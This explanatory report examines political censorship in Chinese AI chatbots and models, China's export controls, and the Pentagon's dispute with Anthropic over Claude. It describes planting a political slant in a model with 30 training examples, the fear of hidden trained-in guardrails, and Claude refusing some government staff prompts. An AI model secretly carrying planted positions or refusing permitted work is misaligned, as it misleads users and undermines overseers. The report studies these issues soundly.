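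Filters on the answer were inconsistent. They stopped a given question on a given service at least once in 349 cases, but in all five runs in only 29 of those. A model words its answer differently each time, so the filter checks different text. The filters were most consistent on questions that are hard to answer without a sensitive term. DeepSeek's filter stopped "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four runs out of five in every language, apparently because any correct answer contains Xi Jinping's name. In one run, Qwen's server sent a complete two-sentence answer to the same question, but the page showed a content warning instead.

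Web search brought in more forbidden material. DeepSeek rarely searched, but the filter stopped 74 percent of its answers when it did, compared with 12 percent when it relied on the model alone. If DeepSeek searched mainly for the more topical questions, that may explain part of the gap. The ten websites that each service's searches returned most often came to 33 in all. Seven of them, including Wikipedia and the New York Times, are inaccessible from mainland China.

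Ablove and colleagues measured only visible blocking, not what the models had learned to say, so Doubao's low count does not show that it answers freely. A model trained to give the official position on Taiwan would rarely set off a filter and would look open by this measure. The results may also be out of date, because all five services have changed since the tests and the current standard took effect eight months after them.

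### What DeepSeek left out of its answers

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, examined a less visible kind of control that the study of the five chatbots did not cover. They tested DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, through DeepSeek's developer interface instead of its chat app. The interface returns both the reasoning and the answer. From China Digital Times, which archives articles censored in China, they took 646 subjects on which the authorities had suppressed at least one article. In February and March 2025 they asked the model in Chinese to comment on each. They also included 20 harmless topics, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal.

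The interface refused outright on only 12 topics. For four, the server rejected the request with the error message "Content Exists Risk", and for the other eight it returned a blank. On another 72, about one in nine, the model discussed the topic in its reasoning, but its final answer contained none of the key words from the question. These cases were most common for topics about the legal system, politics and history, and there were none for technology or the environment.

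A crude keyword test identified the 72 cases, and it would also count an answer as an omission if the answer discussed the subject in other words. None of the 20 harmless topics produced such a case, but that sample is small. A model that dropped the topic one time in nine, whatever the subject, would still show no omissions across 20 topics about one time in ten. The better evidence is that answers on sensitive topics generally kept fewer of the key words from the reasoning than answers on harmless ones, by a margin unlikely to be chance.

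Qiu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the missing content. They gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, and treated its output as the answer R1 should have given. R1's real answers often lacked words found in these expected answers, such as "transparency", "objective" and "government". They made more use of "innovation" and "enhance", two of the most common words in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. This part of the audit is less convincing, because two models will write differently from the same reasoning and "innovation" is hard to avoid in any Chinese text about policy or business.

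The "Content Exists Risk" errors must come from a filter, since the server rejected the request before the model wrote anything. The 72 evasive answers could come from training or from something the service did after the model finished reasoning. The audit did not test R1's weights on another server, so its results do not show which.

DeepSeek's app blocked 30 of 80 questions in Simplified Chinese at least once during the same spring, a far higher rate than the 12 refusals in 646. The comparison is loose because the questions, the models and the number of runs all differed, but DeepSeek may well have filtered developers more lightly than the public. A developer who builds a chatbot for mainland users still has to meet the rules for that product.

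### Users outside China

Both research teams were at American universities. Ablove and colleagues also repeated their tests on public wifi in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025, and found the same filters in all three. A student in Seoul who asked DeepSeek about Tiananmen Square, for example, got no answer. The team ran no tests from mainland China, so they can't show that users there met exactly the same blocks.

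The Interim Measures do not require companies to censor answers to users abroad, since they cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. The companies could have run a separate service for foreigners. Tencent, for example, has applied different censorship policies to WeChat, its messaging app, inside and outside China. A single service is cheaper, though, and a company based in China has other reasons for caution. The ban on harming the nation's image extends well beyond these AI rules, and screenshots of forbidden answers can spread easily.

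It is also hard to tell where the filters ran. Of the main chat connections, only Kimi's went to a machine in mainland China. Baidu's went to Hong Kong, Qwen's to an Alibaba address in the United States, and DeepSeek's and Doubao's mostly to Cloudflare and Akamai, American companies that relay web traffic through machines close to the user. The models and filters behind those relays may well have been in China, but the addresses don't show whether they were.

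All the services except DeepSeek also sent usage data directly to servers in China. Doubao's data included the user's IP address and country, and the data Baidu sent to check for automated users included the full text of the question. Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number to open an account, and some accept only mainland numbers, which are linked to identity cards. All of this contributes to what Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The location of a server makes some difference to the state's access to this data, because officials can seize a machine on their own soil without anyone's help, but it makes very little difference to the content of the answers. If Baidu moved every machine to Singapore but kept its Chinese staff and customers, Beijing could still order the same filters.

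### Apple's search for a Chinese partner

A company such as Baidu is Chinese and sells mainly to Chinese users, so its compliance does not show whether China's power over it comes from its nationality or its market. Apple is American, and its experience suggests that the market is enough to give China that power.

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its devices that includes writing tools, photo editing and an improved Siri. It reached American users that October and European users the following April, but its launch in China was delayed, according to The Next Web's *Apple Intelligence briefly goes live in China without approval*. Apple World Today's *Apple faces a roadblock in launching Apple Intelligence in China* summarises the explanation a senior official at China's Cyberspace Administration gave the Financial Times: foreign companies acting alone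 would face a "difficult and long process", while device makers that used Chinese models the regulator had already approved would find it simple.

The Interim Measures don't ban foreign models; Article 23 only requires foreign investors to obey the investment laws. But the regulator doesn't need a ban if it controls how fast it grants approvals. According to iTiger's *Apple's AI Service for China Receives Official Green Light After Two-Year Wait*, Apple talked to several Chinese companies and chose Alibaba, whose chairman, Joe Tsai, publicly confirmed the deal. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, names Baidu as a second partner.

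Apple accidentally switched the features on in China before it had approval, then quickly withdrew them. The Next Web quoted a warning that even a brief, unintended release could count as providing a service without approval and expose Apple to penalties under the Measures. This reading is cautious but fits Article 2, where the test is whether the public can use the service.

On 15 July the regulator announced that it had registered seven AI services that run on phones, from Apple, Samsung and five Chinese manufacturers, according to MLex's *China clears Apple, Samsung on-device AI services for smartphone rollout* (2026). China's rules apply to models that run on the phone itself, even though these need no data centre. The 2025 standard requires such a phone to carry its own safety module, which checks the model's output against a keyword library. The phone must regularly fetch new keywords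 when it goes online, and keep safety logs that it can upload or export. The company that supplied the model and the chip has to maintain the filter.

Apple needed one more clearance before it could sell the features to consumers. In October the industry ministry issued permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and the image generator Tongyi Wanxiang, to iPhones, according to a newspaper report cited in *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Tim Cook announced the approval in Shanghai (*Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai*, China Daily, 2026), and Apple opened a test version to developers on 4 November.

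In that version, users can have Siri pass some requests to Qwen, ask Qwen about photos and documents, and have it write original text, according to *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026), a report on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). Alibaba's model answers those requests under the rules that bind Alibaba. Apple was free to refuse the arrangement, and for two years it sold iPhones in China without the features. Beijing withheld permission to offer one part of the product in the world's largest phone market. This is conditional leverage, and it would have been just as strong if Apple had planned to serve Chinese users from Singapore.

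As of early December 2026, the features had not reached ordinary users. Apple sent developers a third test version on 1 December, and *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (新浪网 [Sina], 2026) predicted a public release within the month. The release will not include Siri AI, the newer assistant that Apple presented in June 2026. Apple's other devices are still waiting for separate approvals.

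## Chinese models run on servers outside China

Alibaba, DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, so anyone with enough chips can run them outside China without the company's filters, standing instructions or account rules. American companies already build on these weights. For example, Cursor, which makes programming tools, based its Composer 2 model on Kimi 2.5 (Albergotti, 2026, *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*).

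Researchers can use these copies as a natural experiment, because moving the weights to another machine should remove censorship that depends on the company's servers but not censorship that comes from training. A foreign host may add its own filters, so the best evidence comes from weights that researchers download and run themselves.

### DeepSeek R1 without DeepSeek's servers

*R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) studied the version of R1 that DeepSeek released for download. On many questions about China, the model skipped its usual written reasoning and either refused or, far more often, recited an official position. When asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan "has always been an inalienable part of China's sacred territory".

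To study this behaviour, the researchers needed questions that R1 avoided for political reasons rather than out of ordinary caution. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese subjects was unsuitable because many of them asked for something harmful and merely mentioned China, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83 percent of the collection. Counting R1's refusals on those prompts would have attributed to Beijing much behaviour that American models share.

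They therefore built their own set of questions. They derived 96 sensitive topics from China Digital Times, the archive that Qiu and colleagues also used, then gathered questions from Reddit and Twitter and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,164 more. They discarded every question that any of three American models flagged as unsafe, gave the rest to R1, and kept those it didn't answer directly. That left about 10,030 questions in English. R1 had answered 97 percent of them with official language and refused the other 3 percent.

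The researchers kept only the questions that R1 had dodged, so the figure of 10,030 doesn't show how often it dodges. To measure that, they had another model write 30 new questions on each topic. R1 dodged all 30 on 66 of the 96 topics, and more than nine in ten on 86. Its lowest rate was two-thirds, on questions about the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's disastrous industrial campaign of 1958 to 1962.

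Qiu and colleagues had found only 12 outright refusals on 646 subjects when they used DeepSeek's own interface. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an answer made of official phrases does not count as a refusal. Naseh and colleagues identified censorship mainly by the missing reasoning, so they would have missed cases where R1 reasoned about a subject and then left it out of its answer, as it did on 72 of Qiu's subjects. *R1dacted* shows that the refusals and the official language are in the weights, but it doesn't settle where those omissions came from.

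The researchers then put the same 10,030 questions to R1 in other languages and to other DeepSeek models.

| Model | Language | Share refused or answered with official language |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | English | 100% (by selection) |
| R1 | Chinese | 99.6% |
| R1 | Korean | 81.3% |
| R1 | Farsi | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3, on Microsoft's Azure cloud | English | 13.4% |
| Six smaller models trained on R1's output | English | 0.15 to 0.30% |

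Some of the drop in Korean and Farsi comes from the method. The researchers chose the questions because R1 dodged them in English, and it would probably have answered a few on any second attempt. The drop in Farsi is too large to be explained by this alone, and the researchers suggest that DeepSeek put less effort into some languages than others.

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, its general-purpose model. V3 dodged far fewer of the questions than R1, which suggests that DeepSeek added much of the behaviour in later training. Selection exaggerates this gap too. Even so, V3 gave official answers to about one question in eight when run on an American company's servers.

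### Thirty examples

Oddly, almost none of the censorship carried over to the six smaller models. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples to make them by distillation, a method in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one.

Naseh and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and mixed in a few of R1's official answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers in the mix, the model dodged 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. But it also began to dodge questions on other Chinese subjects, and it skipped its reasoning more often on unrelated science questions.

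A developer can therefore put a political position into a model's weights at almost no cost, at least in a small model, and the model remains useful. DeepSeek's smaller models probably didn't pick up such a position because their training data contained few or no examples of it.

The copy of R1 in Ohio keeps the positions that DeepSeek gave it before publication, and nobody in Beijing can update them. Chinese regulators expect a company to revise its list of forbidden words every week, but those revisions don't reach a downloaded copy, which won't have been prepared for a scandal that breaks after the release. China's authority over the developer therefore gives it a lasting but fixed influence over what foreign copies say. It can keep adjusting a model's answers only if the servers are in China.

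### Nine models and 145 questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) compared four Chinese models with five American ones. They asked each model 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events that censors had removed from social media, events in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They repeated the questions in up to 100 separate conversations with each model, in 2023 for most models and in 2025 for DeepSeek and GPT-4o.

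The tests used the models' programming interfaces, not the consumer apps. The results therefore reflect both what a model learned in training and any filter its provider applied to the interface, whereas a test of downloaded weights can separate the two.

When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the questions, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 3 percent. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, even excluding refusals. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

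Pan and Xu considered explanations other than government rules for the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models may learn from Chinese text that is already censored, but then they should do much better in English. They did somewhat better, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the gap with American models. Chinese companies may have less computing power or different customers, but then their models should also fall behind on harmless subjects, and their gap with American models shrank considerably on 30 less sensitive questions.

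They still do not claim that regulation caused the gap, because they observed existing models over a short period, and those models differ in many ways besides the law that applies to their makers. The version of ChatGLM they tested, for example, came out before China's generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused much less than the other Chinese models. That is what one would expect if the rules mattered, but ChatGLM's academic origins could explain its openness just as well.

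### DeepSeek's models over time

SpeechMap, a non-profit project that tracks what models will discuss, compared successive models from a single company. It asked several models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects in English, Chinese and Finnish, with Finnish as a control. An AI model then sorted the replies into complete answers, evasions and refusals.

The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, analysed the results. In Chinese, the V3 model of December 2024 gave complete answers to 52 percent of the questions. The first R1, released a month later, did so for 30 percent, and the updated R1 of May 2025 for 2 percent. In English, the updated model was slightly more open than the first R1.

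The China Media Project attributes the decline to DeepSeek's success. The company's founder attended a symposium with Xi Jinping in February 2025, and by the end of that month 72 local governments were adapting its models for their own services. Pan and Xu give another possible reason, a campaign against the misuse of AI that the internet regulator ran from April to July 2025. The regulator reported that companies had improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. Both explanations fit the dates, but neither source gives direct evidence of an order to DeepSeek. If SpeechMap's answers came from DeepSeek's own servers, new filters there could also explain part of the decline.

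### The language of the question

Tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, found a similar difference between languages. In 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. In a later evaluation, it measured how often models agreed with a list of party talking points. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26 percent of them in Chinese, the same as the updated R1, but with only 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, and it chose the talking points, so the exact multiples deserve some caution, but the direction of its results matches SpeechMap's.

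Chinese models can repeat China's territorial claims even when users ask in English. The updated R1 told English speakers that Arunachal Pradesh, a state India governs, had been part of China since ancient times. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers. DeepSeek's chat model gave acceptable answers to five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and two other Chinese models also did slightly worse in English.

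Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, takes this as a sign that the companies deliberately trained their models to persuade English speakers. Ten questions are too few to support that conclusion, and two of the three gaps are differences of a single answer. A simpler explanation is that the Chinese questions were in Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan but not on the mainland, and so may have steered the models towards Taiwanese text.

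Asking in English may not avoid pro-China answers from newer models on other subjects either. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found its general abilities were about eight months behind the frontier, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*. The website *Model Audit*, which compares models' answers to political questions in English and Chinese, ranks V4 Pro as the most favourable to China in both languages. In English, the model called China's political system a "whole-process people's democracy" and its legal system fundamentally fair and just. The site removed refusals before comparing the models.

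The effect also extends to questions unrelated to China. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), describes an experiment with questions about human rights, opposition and ethnic minorities in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese official messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, sometimes without mentioning the country in the question again. The topic triggered the switch, regardless of the country's relations with China.

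American models also show the slant. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025) compared ChatGPT's answers in Simplified Chinese, the mainland's script, with its answers in Traditional Chinese and found signs of censorship in the Simplified ones. Fortune (2026) reported on an experiment in which researchers gave a model extra training on text scripted by the Chinese state. After 64,000 examples, the model described China as democratic, while the original version called it an autocracy. The researchers could not retrain commercial models in this way, so they asked them the same questions in Chinese and English. Claude Sonnet's Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions than its English answer 68.8 percent of the time, while a model with no difference between languages would score about 50 percent.

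China's government has some influence over models whose developers, operators and servers are all American, through the Chinese text it publishes and the text it deletes. Part of the slant in a Chinese model may have arisen in the same way, without any instruction to the company.

### Retraining a Chinese model

In 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained R1 and published the result as R1 1776. The company identified about 300 topics that R1 avoided and used 40,000 prompts on them, in several languages, to train the model to answer. Naseh and colleagues asked R1 1776 all 10,030 of their questions in English, and it never refused or resorted to official phrasing.

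In another test, a developer who goes by xlr8harder asked several models to carry out 50 requests critical of the Chinese government, such as writing an essay on the Great Firewall. Perplexity's R1 1776 refused many of them when they were in Chinese, according to BusinessGhana's *AI's answers on China differ depending on the language, analysis finds*. Perplexity had trained the model on several languages, but the correction seems to have worked better in English.

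Naseh and colleagues also compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with that of the original R1's answers, where the original had given one. Two OpenAI models judged the answers. One preferred the original's 58 percent of the time, and the other 62.5 percent. In one case R1 1776 falsely described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a democratic manifesto. The judges can make mistakes too, but a model that answers openly on a forbidden subject can still get the facts wrong.

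In July 2026, Albergotti described another method, used by CTGT, an AI company in San Francisco. CTGT trained a new model on the output of DeepSeek V4 Flash and left DeepSeek's own weights unchanged. The DeepSeek model had said there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The new model said the evidence showed that the Chinese state had held them in "internment-type facilities". CTGT ran a test with 152 pairs of questions, each made up of one about China and a similar one that didn't mention it, and used models from four American companies to judge the replies. It found that the censorship had not carried over to the new model.

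The experiment covered one pair of models and does not show why the censorship failed to transfer. CTGT had designed the new model for financial reasoning. If the training examples were mostly about options pricing and cash flow, the model would have picked up few of DeepSeek's political positions and kept those of its base model. The 30 Taiwan examples in *R1dacted* support this explanation, since they taught a model to give evasive answers because the examples were themselves evasive. A company that distils a Chinese model for customer service in Hong Kong could get a very different result.

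Omissions and slant are more likely than refusals to survive retraining. Refusals look much alike, so a company can easily collect them and train against them in bulk. Omissions are harder to spot because a person has to know the missing fact already. Perplexity's list covered 300 topics on which R1 visibly avoided a question, so it may not include topics on which R1 gave a fluent but one-sided answer. CEIAS's results suggest that questions on the relevant topics may not mention China at all.

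Retraining also lets whoever does it choose the answers. Perplexity, which is bound by American law, decided what an uncensored answer about Taiwan should say. A government that distrusts both Beijing and Washington would have to retrain the model itself and run it on its own chips, which few governments can do with a model as large as V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The census of cloud regions found that most countries have no suitable chips.

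### Beijing's draft export controls

All of these remedies depend on Chinese companies continuing to release their weights. On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed rules that could affect those releases. *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), published by the Ministry of Commerce, would add 40 technologies to China's list of banned and restricted technology exports. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters.

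The ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure with AI-written malware, according to Xinhua's *China mulls banning, restricting export of some AI, biomedicine, photovoltaic technologies* (2026). The draft would ban exports of technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of technology that helps find security flaws. It would also ban exports of large models trained on "core data", the most closely protected class in Chinese data law, and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever their size. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) attributes this description of the data rules to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster.

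A ministry spokesperson told Xinhua, the state news agency, that whether a company is exporting a model depends on whether restricted technology moves out of China. Xinhua's Chinese report of the interview describes how each case is treated.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Deploys it locally for a customer abroad | Export, needs a licence |
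| Runs it on its own cloud abroad | Export, automatic licence in lower-risk cases |
| Publishes it as open source | Export, automatic licence |
| Serves it abroad through an API, app or website | Not covered |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' devices | Not covered |

The controls don't cover technology that has already entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. They therefore don't affect copies of R1 and V4 on foreign machines, which no Chinese law could realistically recall. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that the Chinese company Z.ai made the weights of GLM-5.3 public in the same month. But models become outdated quickly, so if Chinese companies stopped publishing new weights, people who wanted a current model would have to use American or European open weights or a model on somebody else's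 servers.

The draft doesn't stop companies from publishing new weights. The spokesperson said approval for open-source releases would come almost as soon as a company applied. But developers who can now publish freely would have to apply, and a ministry can slow or end automatic approval without asking anyone abroad. The ministry also promised, in its published answers to journalists, to adjust the list as technology develops. Its example was removing outdated items, but the promise doesn't rule out adding new ones.

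Officials may have considered going further than the draft, which would not restrict access through apps and APIs. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones.

The exemption for online access matters most for what the models will say, because customers who use the developer's API cannot remove the filters or retrain the model. If the ministry began to refuse licences for weights while online access stayed free, foreign users would get the best Chinese models only in the form that Chinese companies can filter, monitor and switch off. There is no sign that the ministry intends this, though the effect on political answers would be the same whatever the motive. The technologies that the ministry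 has named as dangerous concern hacking, and *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains the distinction between weights and online access as a matter of control over how the technology spreads.

The draft applies to a Chinese developer wherever the foreign servers are, but the spokesperson's test depends partly on where the model originates. If a Chinese company's subsidiary trained a model entirely in Malaysia, the weights might never cross China's border, and the company might then be able to publish them without a licence. However, Chinese engineers' know-how could itself count as restricted technology.

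Public comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December 2026. Since the day of the notice, a temporary rule has required anyone in China who sells a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use there or passes control of its owner to a foreign party to first register the recipient, country, purpose and expected price. The rule also covers deals already under way when the notice appeared. Yuyuan Tantian announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and the Shanghai company MiniMax had registered and could release models openly and license them overseas.

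## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses of Claude

No American regulator gives AI companies a list of forbidden words, and an official who tried to would face a First Amendment obstacle. But the US government also buys AI models, and it can insist on terms as a customer. In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop the remaining limits on what the armed forces could do with Claude. When Anthropic refused, the administration tried to bar it from all federal work and to stop every defence contractor from dealing with it.

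The fullest account of the dispute's origins is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Anthropic gained a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Its terms gave the military more freedom than the public had, including permission for offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

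### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to remove all of Anthropic's restrictions and add a clause letting it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, instructed officials to write "any lawful use" into every department contract for AI services.

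The case for the clause is that elected officials and the law decide what the armed forces may do. The maker of a missile doesn't approve its targets, and voters can't repeal a limit that a company wrote. The Pentagon also had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, said Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. Few commanders would want their plans to depend on such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank on the government's side, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But Thayer objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses, because the military then can't be certain what it can rely on.

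Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael by email that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing statutes were not written to address, so the word "lawful" protects Americans less than it seems to. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

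A Pentagon spokesman said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted the military little, and the dispute was over who decides what is allowed when technology moves faster than the law. A clause allowing lawful use covers more whenever Congress or the department's lawyers permit something new, while a named prohibition stays until both parties agree to change it. Each side therefore had a reason to hold out, even over uses that nobody planned.

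### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts. Hegseth also raised the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs, as a way to get Claude without the limits. Lin later counted it against the government that these threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

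Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that relied on it six months to comply. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon late that day (Liang, 2026, *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk*). Within days, the government's personnel office had blocked Claude, and State Department staff had instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic. Anthropic received the formal letter of designation on 4 March.

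### Who controls a model once it is installed

In a four-page memo setting out the department's justification, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude, or alter its behaviour during a military operation, if the company felt that someone had crossed one of its red lines. Whether a developer can do this depends on who has access to the weights, and Lin's ruling describes in detail how the Pentagon's version differed from the public one.

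| | Claude for ordinary customers | Claude Gov on Pentagon systems |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow its values | Anthropic does this before delivery and cannot alter the installed copy |
| Filters | Detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Anthropic's standard list of prohibited uses | Fewer prohibitions, which Anthropic has no technical means to enforce |

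Once the Pentagon or its main contractor has installed a model, Anthropic can't read the prompts, change the answers or switch it off. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and the cloud providers test before anyone may use it. The two disputed limits were promises in a contract. If an officer had used Claude to search through Americans' messages, Anthropic would not have known, and the only possible obstacle would have been any tendency to refuse that it had trained into the model.

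These findings rest on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The findings are probably right, because the government had strong reason to rebut the statements and didn't, and it reported no tampering from its own audit of the installed software. By the summer its lawyers were telling Lin that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Their remaining fear was that Anthropic might secretly train its own policy views into a future version. Parloff (2026) records the government's worry about undisclosed guardrails that reflect a company's private morality in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, a live account of the hearing on 30 July.

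That fear has some basis. Thirty training examples were enough to make a small Qwen model dodge questions about Taiwan, and a tester who never raised the subject could easily have missed the change. But any developer's model could be changed this way, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" systems. The department also decides when to install a new version, so it could keep the old one indefinitely, just as a downloaded copy of R1 keeps the positions it had at release.

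### Two courts, opposite answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges to the designations go to different courts. Lin's case concerned a 2010 law about sabotage of national security systems by "an adversary". The other, a 2018 law, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" the government's information technology. Challenges to its use go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit.

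Lin suspended the measures on 26 March while the case continued. Her order left the Pentagon free to use other suppliers, but Semafor reported that it eased fears that Anthropic would lose customers well beyond defence. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

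In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that the government had punished the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misapplied a statute about covert sabotage to an openly stated negotiating position. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring contractors from any dealings with Anthropic. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1.

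Both courts had to decide whether the government acted because of what Anthropic said or because of what it refused to sign. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints the reasoning of the D.C. Circuit majority. The majority reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, and Amodei had published a long essay on AI weapons in January 2026, yet the department kept negotiating and acted only when talks over the clause broke down. Lin drew the opposite conclusion, reasoning that the limits had been in place for two years without anyone calling them a security risk, and that the idea first appeared after newspapers had reported the dispute. Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among its reasons.

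The dates don't settle the question, because Amodei refused the clause and criticised the department in the same statement. The scale of the response supports Lin's reading. A department that had merely lost confidence in Claude could have stopped buying it without telling a shipbuilder's accounts office to stop using it too. But the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only Claude's exclusion from the Pentagon's own supply chain, and the refused contract term is enough to explain that exclusion.

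The judges also disagreed about what Claude's training showed. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution, whose principles include respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority relied on the fact that restrictions built into Claude had, more than once, stopped it from doing what government users asked. Before Lin, the government kept citing the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial model refused some staff prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. The majority also cited a dispute about Claude's use in an overseas operation. According to Lin, the dispute began with an Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection.

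Under the majority's reading, values that a developer openly trains into a model can contribute to a finding of supply chain risk. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what else might qualify. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the statute did not authorise the action. Frazier similarly argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

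Neither dispute is over. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction. The government had already appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was also expected to appeal against her August ruling. The Pentagon has kept treating Anthropic as a designated risk, as Michael said publicly after Lin's ruling, according to the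 Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*.

### Where the pressure came from

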